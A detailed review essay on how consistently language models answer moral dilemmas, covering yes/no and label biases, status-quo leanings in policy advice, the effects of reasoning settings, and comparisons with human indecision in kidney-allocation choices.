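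Answering no to both wordings of a dilemma isn't always contradictory. 404 Media describes the Reddit rewordings as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA abbreviates the forum's name. Someone who thinks either choice is fine should answer no to both. This could explain part of the gap if models are more permissive than people. It can't explain answering no to both leaving the call and staying on it, because the person has to do one or the other. People could also treat both choices as acceptable, and their gap was small.

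These results concern models from 2024, but Huang tested ten newer models and found that the form of the answer influenced the verdict in all of them. Huang also separated the effects of the answer word, its position and the affirmative verdict. Cheung and colleagues' fourth study points to post-training as the likely source of both biases.

### A policy that already exists

A related tendency appears in advice about public policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when told the pause was existing policy and asked about repealing it, it advised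 keeping it.

The researchers built 24 such scenarios from four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality), three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented each version once as a new initiative and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 replies in all. Another AI model sorted these into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

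On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead with an existing plan about 70% of the time and with a new one about 34% of the time. ScholarPeer reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other features of the prompts. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation. Two models released in 2026 showed the same pattern.

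The experiment can't separate a preference for the status quo from omission bias, because keeping a policy also requires no action. The two questions also aren't quite the same morally. People may have made plans around an existing rule, and whoever adopted it probably had reasons. A sensible adviser could therefore favour keeping the rule when the decision is close, but should give much less weight to what is already in place when the trade-off is very lopsided. The 70% and 34% are averages over trade-offs of every size, so they can't be used to tell whether the chatbots did this.

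In the same project, the researchers found no strong sign of resistance to change in advice on recipes or home heating, so a general resistance to change doesn't explain the lean either.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Comparing verdicts works only if the answers contain them, and many moral questions don't have two options. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, compared the principles behind free-text answers instead. Their method has five steps:

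1. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, writes five paraphrases of a moral question. An automatic filter keeps those that are close in meaning but different in wording.
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase in its own words.
3. A language model reads each question and answer and writes a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment that could lie behind the answer. In one of the examples, the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting, the answer is "never", and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win".
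4. Another program turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar each pair of rules is. The rules and their similarities form a graph.
5. Each rule receives a weight, its share of the total similarity in the graph: $p_i=\sum_j \mathrm{sim}_{ij}\big/\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{sim}_{ij}$. The final score combines the entropy of these weights with $\lambda$, the average similarity between rules.

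The researchers intended a higher score to mean more consistency, but the printed formula doesn't quite do this. It is $1-I/\log n$, where $I=\lambda\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ and $n$ is the number of rules. Five identical rules should score 1, but the formula gives them 2 or more, or 0 or less if one adds the minus sign that entropy normally has. The published scores would make sense if they were $\lambda$ times the entropy, divided by $\log n$.

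On that reading, the score is little more than an average similarity. If four rules closely resemble one another (a similarity of 0.9 for each pair) and a fifth resembles none of them (0.2), the average similarity between pairs is 0.62. The entropy term lowers this by only a few percent, to a score of about 0.6, because the weights stay fairly even unless one rule differs extremely from the others.

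Bonagiri and colleagues used the method to test 11 models on 10,000 questions. The best score was 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4. Changing how the models' replies were sampled did not improve consistency, so random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of the inconsistency. The researchers conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. But a score of 0.681 doesn't mean that a model contradicted itself 32% of the time, and it is hard to call the score low without knowing how people would score on the same paraphrases.

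The method's main advantage is that it can detect when a model's reasons change but its verdict doesn't. For example, a model might advise silence about the timesheet in one answer because friends deserve loyalty, and in another because nobody should accuse a colleague without proof. Comparing verdicts would miss this difference, which matters because the two principles would lead to different advice if the colleague were a stranger who had confessed.

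But a person could hold both of those principles without contradiction. The score falls whenever the rules differ, even if they don't conflict. It can also fall because a paraphrase changed the meaning or because the model that extracted the rules misread an answer. Detecting actual contradictions requires a method closer to logic.

### Contradictions within one ethical theory

In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested whether a model applies a single ethical theory coherently, setting aside disagreements between theories. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the style of duty-based ethics, three in the style of utilitarianism (the best-known form of outcome-based ethics) and three in the style of virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Each prompt states the scenario, adds a sentence of argument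 and ends with "Is this morally correct?"

Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, three fairly small open models, answered all 36 prompts. Gemini-based software agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The researchers then compared the three answers in each set, two at a time. Two answers conflict if, for example, one requires sharing library funds equally and the other permits favouring the busiest branches.

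The abstract cites contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from one scenario under duty-based ethics, in which seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even 18% is probably too high, because the prompts in a set often aren't morally the same. In the scenario behind the 78%, a dying mother with dementia keeps asking for her late husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The first prompt says this lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and asks whether "this" is morally correct. The second says telling her the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect her, and also asks whether "this" is morally correct. A model that approves of the lie should therefore answer yes to the first and no to the second.

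GPT-OSS-20B took a stable position on this case. It called the lie morally defensible in its first answer, called rigid truth-telling questionable in its second, and said in its third that lying could be justified. Nokhiz and colleagues nevertheless recorded conflicts in two of the three pairs of answers, so the logical translation must have detected something other than a change of verdict.

The researchers work through one conflict between Llama's answers in detail, but it is no more convincing. In one answer, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in the other, it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and considering the long-term consequences. The researchers treat each answer as a strict definition of moral correctness and conclude that the two don't completely align. Most readers would see the same vague thought in different words. If there is a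 fault, it is hedging, since neither answer commits to much.

The utilitarian prompts have a different problem, which is that the expected results vary between them. In one prompt for the library scenario, funding small rural branches would produce benefits that outweigh the added convenience for city users. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use across the city. A utilitarian should change their verdict when the expected results change, so a model that gave opposite answers here might be applying the theory correctly.

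Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may introduce unintended cues and that translating it into logic can lose nuance. Holding the theory fixed is still useful because it rules out a change of theory as a legitimate reason for a changed answer. A stronger test would use far more than four scenarios and vary only the wording, keeping the facts and the option asked about the same.

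## Is a changed answer a changed judgment, or an effect of the answer format?

In many cases, the answer changes because of the format. Models can be biased towards a particular word, letter or position in a list, and when a researcher changes the layout, the same bias favours a different course of action. When researchers separate these biases from the model's stance, the stance is more consistent than the model's yes-or-no answers. But this doesn't establish whether a user who asks about one option and then the other would get consistent advice.

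### "Case 1" or "(A)"

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from 2018, people decided who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put similar choices to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model. A program generated 50,000 scenarios, but GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of them because of the cost. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". In one scenario, the car either drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red, or swerves into a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside.

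Takemoto then estimated how much each attribute of the victims, such as their age or number, changed the chance that a model would spare them. Most of the models preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, as people do, and GPT-4 held both preferences more strongly than people. PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups, but its explanations undermine that result, because it often justified saving the smaller group by writing, falsely, that fewer people would die.

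Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the Llama 2 experiment and got almost identical results. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" but kept the scenarios the same. With the new labels, Llama 2 either picked (B) or gave no valid answer almost every time, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks (B) should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked the scenarios and found that Takemoto's program had distributed the attributes unevenly. When a larger group competed with a smaller one, Case 1 was the option that saved the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always picks the second option would therefore save the larger group only 25% of the time, and would appear to prefer smaller groups by 50 percentage points. The effect is smaller when a model leans less strongly towards one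 label. Under the original labels, Llama 2 split 53–47 in favour of Case 1, which by itself would create a preference for larger groups of only 3 points.

On a balanced set of scenarios, GPT-4 and some other larger models still had fairly consistent preferences, but many of those preferences differed from the ones Takemoto reported. GPT-4 also picked Case 2 in 59% of scenarios and Case 1 in 33%, although neither label was now associated with better outcomes.

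Oh and Demberg next gave four open models 16 versions of the prompt. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, changed its choice in about 11% of scenarios when only the punctuation changed, in 20% when letters replaced the case numbers, and in 37% when "Case 2" came before "Case 1". It made the same choice under all 16 versions in only 12.6% of scenarios.

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers may have changed by chance, and they don't report how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same. Requiring the same answer across all sixteen versions is also a strict test, since a model with an independent 10% chance of changing its answer at each of 15 rewordings would stay constant in only 21% of scenarios ($0.9^{15}$).

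How often the answers changed also depended heavily on which attribute was being compared. In scenarios that differed in a single attribute, swapping the two outcomes made Llama 3.1 70B inconsistent in 4% of choices between humans and pets, but in 76% of choices between men and women. The higher rate isn't obviously a failing, because someone who values men's and women's lives equally has no moral reason to choose either and, if forced to choose, can only use the labels.

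Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments are untenable, and that current models are incapable of complex moral reasoning. The first conclusion is fair for the Llama 2 results, but Oh and Demberg never ran the reworded prompts on GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 70B still preferred humans over pets under most of the rewordings. The second conclusion best fits Llama 2, the smallest model. With lettered options, it did no better than chance even when one option killed people and the other spared them, whereas Llama 3.1 70B averaged 94%.

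*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a critique of psychological tests on language models, uses this episode to ask, "If moral preferences flip with parentheses, can we trust the measurement itself?" Answering that requires measuring how much the format affects a model's answers.

### When the format triggers a refusal

A format can also suppress an answer without changing the model's underlying stance. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which agreed less often to divert the trolley. Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four versions of that prompt. GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of replies to the original, 100% when the prompt described the case instead of naming it, and 99% when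 it asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

Under the original prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, so its support for pulling the lever under other versions was not a switch from opposition. In the footbridge case, none of its replies was yes under any of the four versions. Its stance was therefore the common one, to divert the trolley but not push the man. A study that used only the original prompt would have missed its support for diverting the trolley.

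Calling an act permissible is a weaker claim than answering yes to "Should I?", because an act can be permissible without being advisable. GPT-4o mini therefore did not strictly contradict itself when it almost always advised against the push but called it permissible in 92% of replies. This difference in wording can't explain GPT-4o's jump to 100%, though, because the prompt that described the case still used "Should I?"

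Answers can also change with the date of the test. The same prompt and the same version of GPT-4o produced 30% yes answers on one date and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. Huang found a similar shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over seven weeks, one effect of option order roughly halved, while the effect of swapping "approve" and "oppose" stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing two dilemmas it used to answer, although its name in Anthropic's system never changed.

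### Separating the verdict from the word

Himmelreich mentions in a footnote that GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to the trolley question even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it was evidently biased towards the word itself. Such a bias is hard to detect in an ordinary test because a yes-or-no answer combines the verdict, the word that expresses it, and that word's position in the prompt.

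Huang designed a set of tests to distinguish changed judgments from effects of the answer format. They use 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from earlier research, on subjects such as assisted suicide, tyrannicide and paying a ransom. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million requests, each in a fresh conversation. Some models refused to answer the two dilemmas about veterinary care, so the main results cover the other 18.

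The basic unit is the *flip pair*: two prompts that pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer. In the timesheet case, a pair might be "Do you approve of reporting her?" and "Do you oppose reporting her?" A "yes" to the first endorses reporting, and so does a "no" to the second. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses reporting when it has to say "yes" to do so, and $p_-$ the probability when it has to say "no". Then

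$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the stance and $b$ the bias. Turning the equations round gives $p_\pm=\tfrac12(1+z\pm b)$. A lean towards "yes" raises one probability and lowers the other, so it cancels out of the sum and appears in the difference.

Suppose a model endorses reporting 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of reporting, and 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1, a slight lean towards reporting. Its bias is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, a strong lean towards answering "no", which it does 80% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was against reporting, while one who asked only the second would conclude that it was in favour.

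Since probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of $z$ and $b$ cannot add up to more than 1. A model with a stance of 0.8 can show a bias of at most 0.2, however strongly it favors a particular word. A test of easy questions, on which models take firm stances, will therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest bias in the study. When the prompt listed "yes" before "no", its average $b$ was −0.91, which means that it said "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". The cause could have been either the word "no" or its place at the end. When the prompt listed "no" first, the bias shrank to about −0.48. Half the sum of the two figures is the part that follows the word, and half their difference is the part that follows the position:

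$$b_{\text{word}}=\tfrac12(-0.91-0.48)\approx-0.70,\qquad b_{\text{position}}=\tfrac12(-0.91+0.48)\approx-0.21$$

So most of the bias came from the word itself, and the rest from a tendency to choose whichever option came last. The exact split is less certain than the total, because Sonnet 4.5 failed to give a usable answer about 35% of the time when "no" came first, but only about 3% of the time when "yes" came first.

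Neutrality probably doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.5 tended to reject both "approve" and "oppose". Someone who feels neutral can honestly answer "no" to both, but should also do so when answering in code, with letters standing for yes and no. Sonnet 4.5's lean towards rejecting disappeared when it answered this way, at least in the 11 dilemmas with enough usable answers. GPT-5.4 mini's results also count against neutrality as the explanation. With reasoning off, it was close to evenly split on 17 of the 18 dilemmas but had almost no lean towards "yes" or "no".

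Replacing the words with letters doesn't solve the problem, however. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the letter B instead (−0.40), much as Llama 2 had in the Moral Machine scenarios.

### A preference for affirming

In a yes-or-no test, "yes" always affirms what the question proposes, so a tendency to affirm and a tendency to prefer the word "no" could cancel each other out. Reversing the question and the order of the options doesn't separate the two tendencies, because affirming still requires the word "yes".

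Huang's letter tests avoid this. "A" means yes in half of the prompts and no in the other half, and the prompts also vary the verb and the order of the options. Averaging over the prompts removes any preference for a letter or for a place in the list. The remaining effect is *verdict attachment*, a preference for affirming (or denying) a proposition regardless of which course of action it endorses.

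When it answers without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, would rank among the least biased models on the yes-or-no test alone. Its overall bias was −0.08, with a word component of −0.03, and neither was clearly different from zero. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning that it affirmed about 71% of the propositions. An unbiased model would have affirmed half, because each course of action appeared equally often as something to approve and something to oppose. Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.26) and GPT-5.4 mini (+0.22) showed weaker preferences for affirming.

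It isn't clear why Luna's preference disappears when it answers "yes" or "no". A lean towards the word "no" could be hiding it. But when Huang used "I do" and "I do not" as labels with interchangeable meanings, Luna leaned towards "I do", the opposite of what that explanation predicts. The preference might instead arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code.

The result also depends on the verb. Huang reran the tests on Luna and two Claude models, reversing the question by asking about the alternative action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Cheung and colleagues had reversed questions this way in the study that discovered the yes-no bias. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and a lean towards "no" of −0.29 appeared in the yes-or-no test. The Claude models' existing lean grew from −0.91 to −0.96 in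 Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.94 in Haiku 4.5.

The headline figure of +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to one kind of question and shouldn't be treated as a general trait. The lean towards "no" is more robust. It was strongest when the questions named the two actions, as a person seeking advice would probably do.

### Unbiased or merely decided?

Huang uses the *graded ruler*, the set of 24 ratings behind the stance θ, to distinguish an unbiased model from one that merely has a firm view. The model answers questions such as "How morally acceptable is it to…?" on a scale of 0–10 or 0–100. The wording varies in which end of the scale comes first and in whether the key word is "acceptable", "right" or "should". Each rating comes from a separate conversation, so the model can't adjust one to match another.

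Different versions of the rating scale gave similar results. The stance typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the yes-or-no biases reached 0.9. The ratings also showed real disagreement between models. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial course as almost entirely right (+0.99), while the other models averaged about −0.67, firmly against it. Gemini's written reasons and free-text decisions agreed with its ratings, so this difference was a matter of judgment.

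Huang then combined the ruler with the yes-or-no answers to fit *m* (the push from the format) and *s* (small in a decisive model). The fit suggests that three models with almost no bias in the yes-or-no test had little else in common:

| Model | Dilemmas near an even split | What the fit suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 17 of 18 | The format had many chances to tip the answer and rarely did (*m* = −0.03) |
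| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 18 | Firm stances concealed a lean towards "no" and an opposing lean towards the first option |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | Not informative | The model was so decisive (*s* = 0.03) that the test could hardly measure its susceptibility |

Even the first result isn't proof of immunity, because the margin of error for *m* runs from −0.12 to +0.09.

Huang also used the fit to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas, and recorded the predictions before decoding the yes-or-no answers. The predicted bias was −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. Susceptibility and decisiveness therefore predict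 average bias reasonably well, but they can't yet be used to identify the questions on which a model will contradict itself.

### What more reasoning repairs

Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the largest biases. The table compares each model without reasoning and with the most reasoning Huang tested. In the second column, a negative number means a lean towards "no".

| Model | Bias in the yes-or-no test | Preference for affirming (letter test) |
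|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | +0.03 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

GPT-5.4 mini was more biased at the low reasoning setting than with no reasoning. Its yes-or-no bias rose to +0.19 and its preference for affirming rose to +0.32. Reasoning nearly halved Luna's preference for affirming but hardly changed its yes-or-no bias, so a reader who saw only the yes-or-no results might have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

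In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the lean towards the last option (from −0.13 to −0.02), but most of the lean towards the word "no" remained. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, so a change in Anthropic's systems could have contributed.

A model may not reason even when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests, and Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1%. A study that compares "off" with "low" in these models is therefore mostly comparing two sets of answers produced without reasoning.

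Himmelreich's results also suggest that reasoning helps with some formats and not others. In the switch case, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini were far steadier than GPT-4o, answering yes in at least 86% of replies to every version of the prompt. They were less steady in the footbridge case. Under the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and answered yes 2% of the time. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini never refused and answered yes 71% of the time. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, rejected the push under every version.

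### Decisions in free text

If the inconsistency comes from the answer code, the obvious remedy is to remove the code. Huang showed models two courses of action and told them to choose one and state their choice in their own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. Two judge models from different developers then read every reply and recorded which course the model had chosen, if any.

Of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, 97.5% committed to a course according to both judges. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 of their disagreements were about whether a reply had committed at all, not which course it chose. Huang then checked 120 difficult cases by hand. The direction of a decision was again almost never in doubt, but Huang agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78% on whether there was a decision.

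The free-text decisions also matched the stance from the graded ruler. The correlation between the two across dilemmas, computed separately for each configuration, had a median of 0.87. The free-text decisions correlated equally well with the stance calculated from the yes-or-no answers after the biases had cancelled out. *GYROval* cites a study of survey questions in which correcting for order and label effects left answers that were close to random, but in Huang's dilemmas the correction left a stance that three different methods could recover.

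A correlation of 0.87 means that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, from those where the model most favours following the rule to those where it most favours breaking it. The methods can still disagree somewhat on individual dilemmas, especially those where the model leans only slightly.

The 97.5% figure comes from recent models that were told to make a decision, and older and smaller models may commit less readily when answering in their own words. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records 31 free-text answers to trolley questions. Several contain no verdict, including one that opens with "There is no one right answer."

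### How far these results reach

Huang's 1.35 million requests make the figures for each dilemma very precise, but the study's main panel has only 18 dilemmas, and most of them may well have been in the models' training data. Some of the smaller biases may also be due to chance. Of the 276 estimates in the main chart, 139 differ from zero by the usual standard, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. After a correction for the number of tests, and with the smallest effects excluded, 20 of the 23 configurations still have at least one bias. The exceptions are both Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning.

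The study also never changed the text of any story, so it measures how much the form of the question affects the answer but can't show whether a model would notice a morally important change in the facts.

Models can also give nearly the same answer when the meaning of a question changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts by altering a word or two. People and models then rated the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People gave a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o mini gave them 3.86 and 3.81. It also rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito almost as unethical as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

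Across all 30 acts, GPT-4o mini's ratings before and after the change had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. Llama 3.1 70B responded more to the changes (0.80), and its correlation did not differ significantly from people's after correction. Some of the altered sentences look like typing errors, which a model might correct without saying so, but the instructions stated that strange wording was intentional. A naive measure of consistency would have given GPT-4o mini an almost perfect score, so a test of consistency should include some changes that ought to alter the verdict.

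### Which contradictions remain

A tendency to answer "no" is enough to explain most of the contradictory yes-or-no answers from Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, without any change of judgment. It probably also explains many of the reversals that Cheung and colleagues found in GPT-4-class models, since most of those models leaned towards "no" too. Huang didn't test any of those models, so this is an inference from their successors.

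Cheung and colleagues still found omission bias when they asked about both the action and the inaction, so a preference for one answer word can't explain it. Chatbots' tendency to defend existing policies doesn't depend on an answer code either, because the researchers classified the advice by its content.

Even if the format biases an answer, the user still receives it. Someone who asks Sonnet 4.5 whether to report the colleague, and tells it to reply with yes or no, may get a "no" that is weak evidence of the model's stance. Huang argues that the problem comes from forcing a decision through a code, and that free text avoids it. But the free-text prompts changed two things at once, removing the yes and no and asking what the model would do without singling out either course. People who want advice often ask about the option they already have in mind, and no experiment described here compares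 free-text replies to "Should I report her?" and "Should I keep this to myself?" with everything else kept the same.

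## Do models show doubt where people do?

People deciding which of two patients should get the only available kidney flip a coin about 30% of the time when they are allowed to. Given the same option, most GPT-4-class models almost never do. Models also repeat their own choices far more reliably than people agree with one another, but this is limited evidence that models have less doubt, because one person who answers the same question many times doesn't vary much either.

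### How often people hesitate

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues showed 15 pairs of imaginary kidney patients to two groups of about 60 Americans each. Each description gave the patient's age, number of dependent children, and drinks per day before diagnosis. One group had to pick a patient. The other group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

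Many people who flipped the coin apparently had a slight preference between the patients but didn't consider it a good enough reason to let someone die. For one pair of patients, 35 of 62 people flipped, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. If undecided people picked at random when forced to choose, the more popular patients would have received about 77% of the forced votes, but they received 83%. According to the researchers, people who have to choose between someone who has three drinks a week and someone who has four overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could.

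In a second study, 132 people judged 40 pairs each with the coin available, and 26 of them never used it. The researchers fitted several rules to the answers of the other 106. The simplest rule gives each patient a value $u$ and predicts a coin flip when the two values are close:

$$|u(A)-u(B)|\le\lambda$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ differs from person to person. This rule fitted best for 29 people. For another 22, the best rule predicted a flip when both values were high, as if the person thought that both patients deserved the kidney. A coin flip can therefore express different kinds of doubt.

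Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their minds. In the larger of two studies, 52 people judged the same six pairs of patients up to 20 times over two weeks. The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on three clear pairs and 86–88% on three contested ones, and only five people never changed an answer.

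People changed their answers most often on pairs that were close calls by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from each person's other choices. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar research in which 8–20% of people reversed their verdict on dilemmas like the trolley problem when asked again.

### Fourteen pairs, sixty times each

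*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, on 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' research. In nine of the pairs, the patients differed in only one respect. Each model answered all 14 questions in one conversation, and the researchers repeated the conversation 60 times at temperature 1.

People chose against the majority in 17.3% of their answers. For models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main results give 3.0% for GPT-4o, but in the more detailed appendix results it picked the same patient in all 60 runs on 13 of the 14 pairs and in 59 of 60 on the other, which implies about 0.1%.

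The models agreed on more than the obvious answers. Like most people, they generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers, but when the two considerations conflicted, they often weighed them differently from people. In a second experiment, 289 people tended to put age ahead of drinking habits, though some chose an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. On several of the contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' research, most models chose the patient most people had rejected.

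The researchers then repeated the first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people did. Because models' answers often depend on the wording of a prompt, the researchers also tried replacing the coin with each of four other neutral options:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
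- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the neutral option, but that choice remained rare overall. An objection to leaving a life to chance therefore can't be the main reason models avoided the coin.

Putting each pair in a fresh conversation made a small difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped the coin every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking habits, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so on one. So even where these models were indecisive, they flipped every time, whereas people disagreed about when to flip. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so those choices are poor evidence of moral doubt.

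These results seem to conflict with Mahajan and colleagues' finding that many models readily call two values equal or say that the answer depends. The kidney pairs may have been easier for a model to decide. When two patients differ only in how much they drink, there is one listed reason to prefer the lighter drinker and none to prefer the other. A model that applies this reason mechanically has no competing reason to consider, while a person may doubt that drinking should matter at all.

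### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

The 17.3% figure mostly measures disagreement between people, each of whom judged each pair once, while the models' figures measure how often one model departs from its own most common choice. A group can be evenly divided when most of its members have firm views. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' contested pairs, people split 53–47 overall, but the average person chose the patient they usually favored 86% of the time.

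| Who answers | Answers that depart from the most common choice |
|---|---|
| Many people, once each, on the 14 pairs | 17.3% |
| One person, repeatedly, on clear pairs | 1% or less |
| One person, repeatedly, on contested pairs | 12–14% |
| One model, 60 times, on the 14 pairs | 0.2–6.2% |

The models look much less unusual when compared with one person answering repeatedly than with a group of people. Nobody seems to have retested people on the same 14 pairs, so an exact comparison isn't possible. But Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with repeated pairs, half designed to be clear and half to be contested. Across all the repeated pairs, people departed from their usual choice about 4% of the time in the smaller study and 7% in the larger one. Some models fall within or near that range, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are well below it.

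Variation across repeated samples from a model differs from one person's doubt. A person remembers earlier answers, gets tired, and may change their mind over two weeks. Each new run of a model starts from the same point. A higher temperature makes the runs vary more but adds no new reason to doubt the answer.

In this study, temperature probably mattered even less than the researchers thought. They report that most models reversed their choices on the same two pairs when the temperature was 0 or 2 instead of 1. This looks like a labelling error, because swapping the two pairs in the results for temperatures 0 and 2 removes nearly all of the reversals. If so, GPT-4o favoured the same patient in every pair at all three temperatures.

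Changing an irrelevant detail of the prompt is a better way to find weak preferences. Swapping the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o's in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. Nearly all the changes across models involved patients with different numbers of dependents. A model can thus give the same answer in 60 runs and still only slightly prefer it.

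*Who Gets the Kidney?* defends comparing one model with many people on practical grounds. If a single system answers everyone who asks, its distribution of answers replaces the variety that many human advisers would have provided. That is a good reason to care about uniformity, but it doesn't show that the model is more certain than a typical person.

The coin-flip results are stronger evidence on that point. Someone who flips a coin expresses their own doubt in a single answer, so it is reasonable to compare that answer with a single answer from a model. Even then, a model that never flips is behaving as some people do, since about a fifth of the people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study never flipped either.

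### What fine-tuning repaired

The researchers also tried to make models choose more like people. They fine-tuned four open models (trained them further) on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the same people's remaining ten decisions. Qwen 3 14B improved most, with accuracy rising from 58% to 77% on forced choices and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. A decision tree, a much simpler program trained only on these decisions, did about as well (78% and 64%).

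Before fine-tuning, none of the four models flipped the coin. Afterwards they flipped it fairly often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

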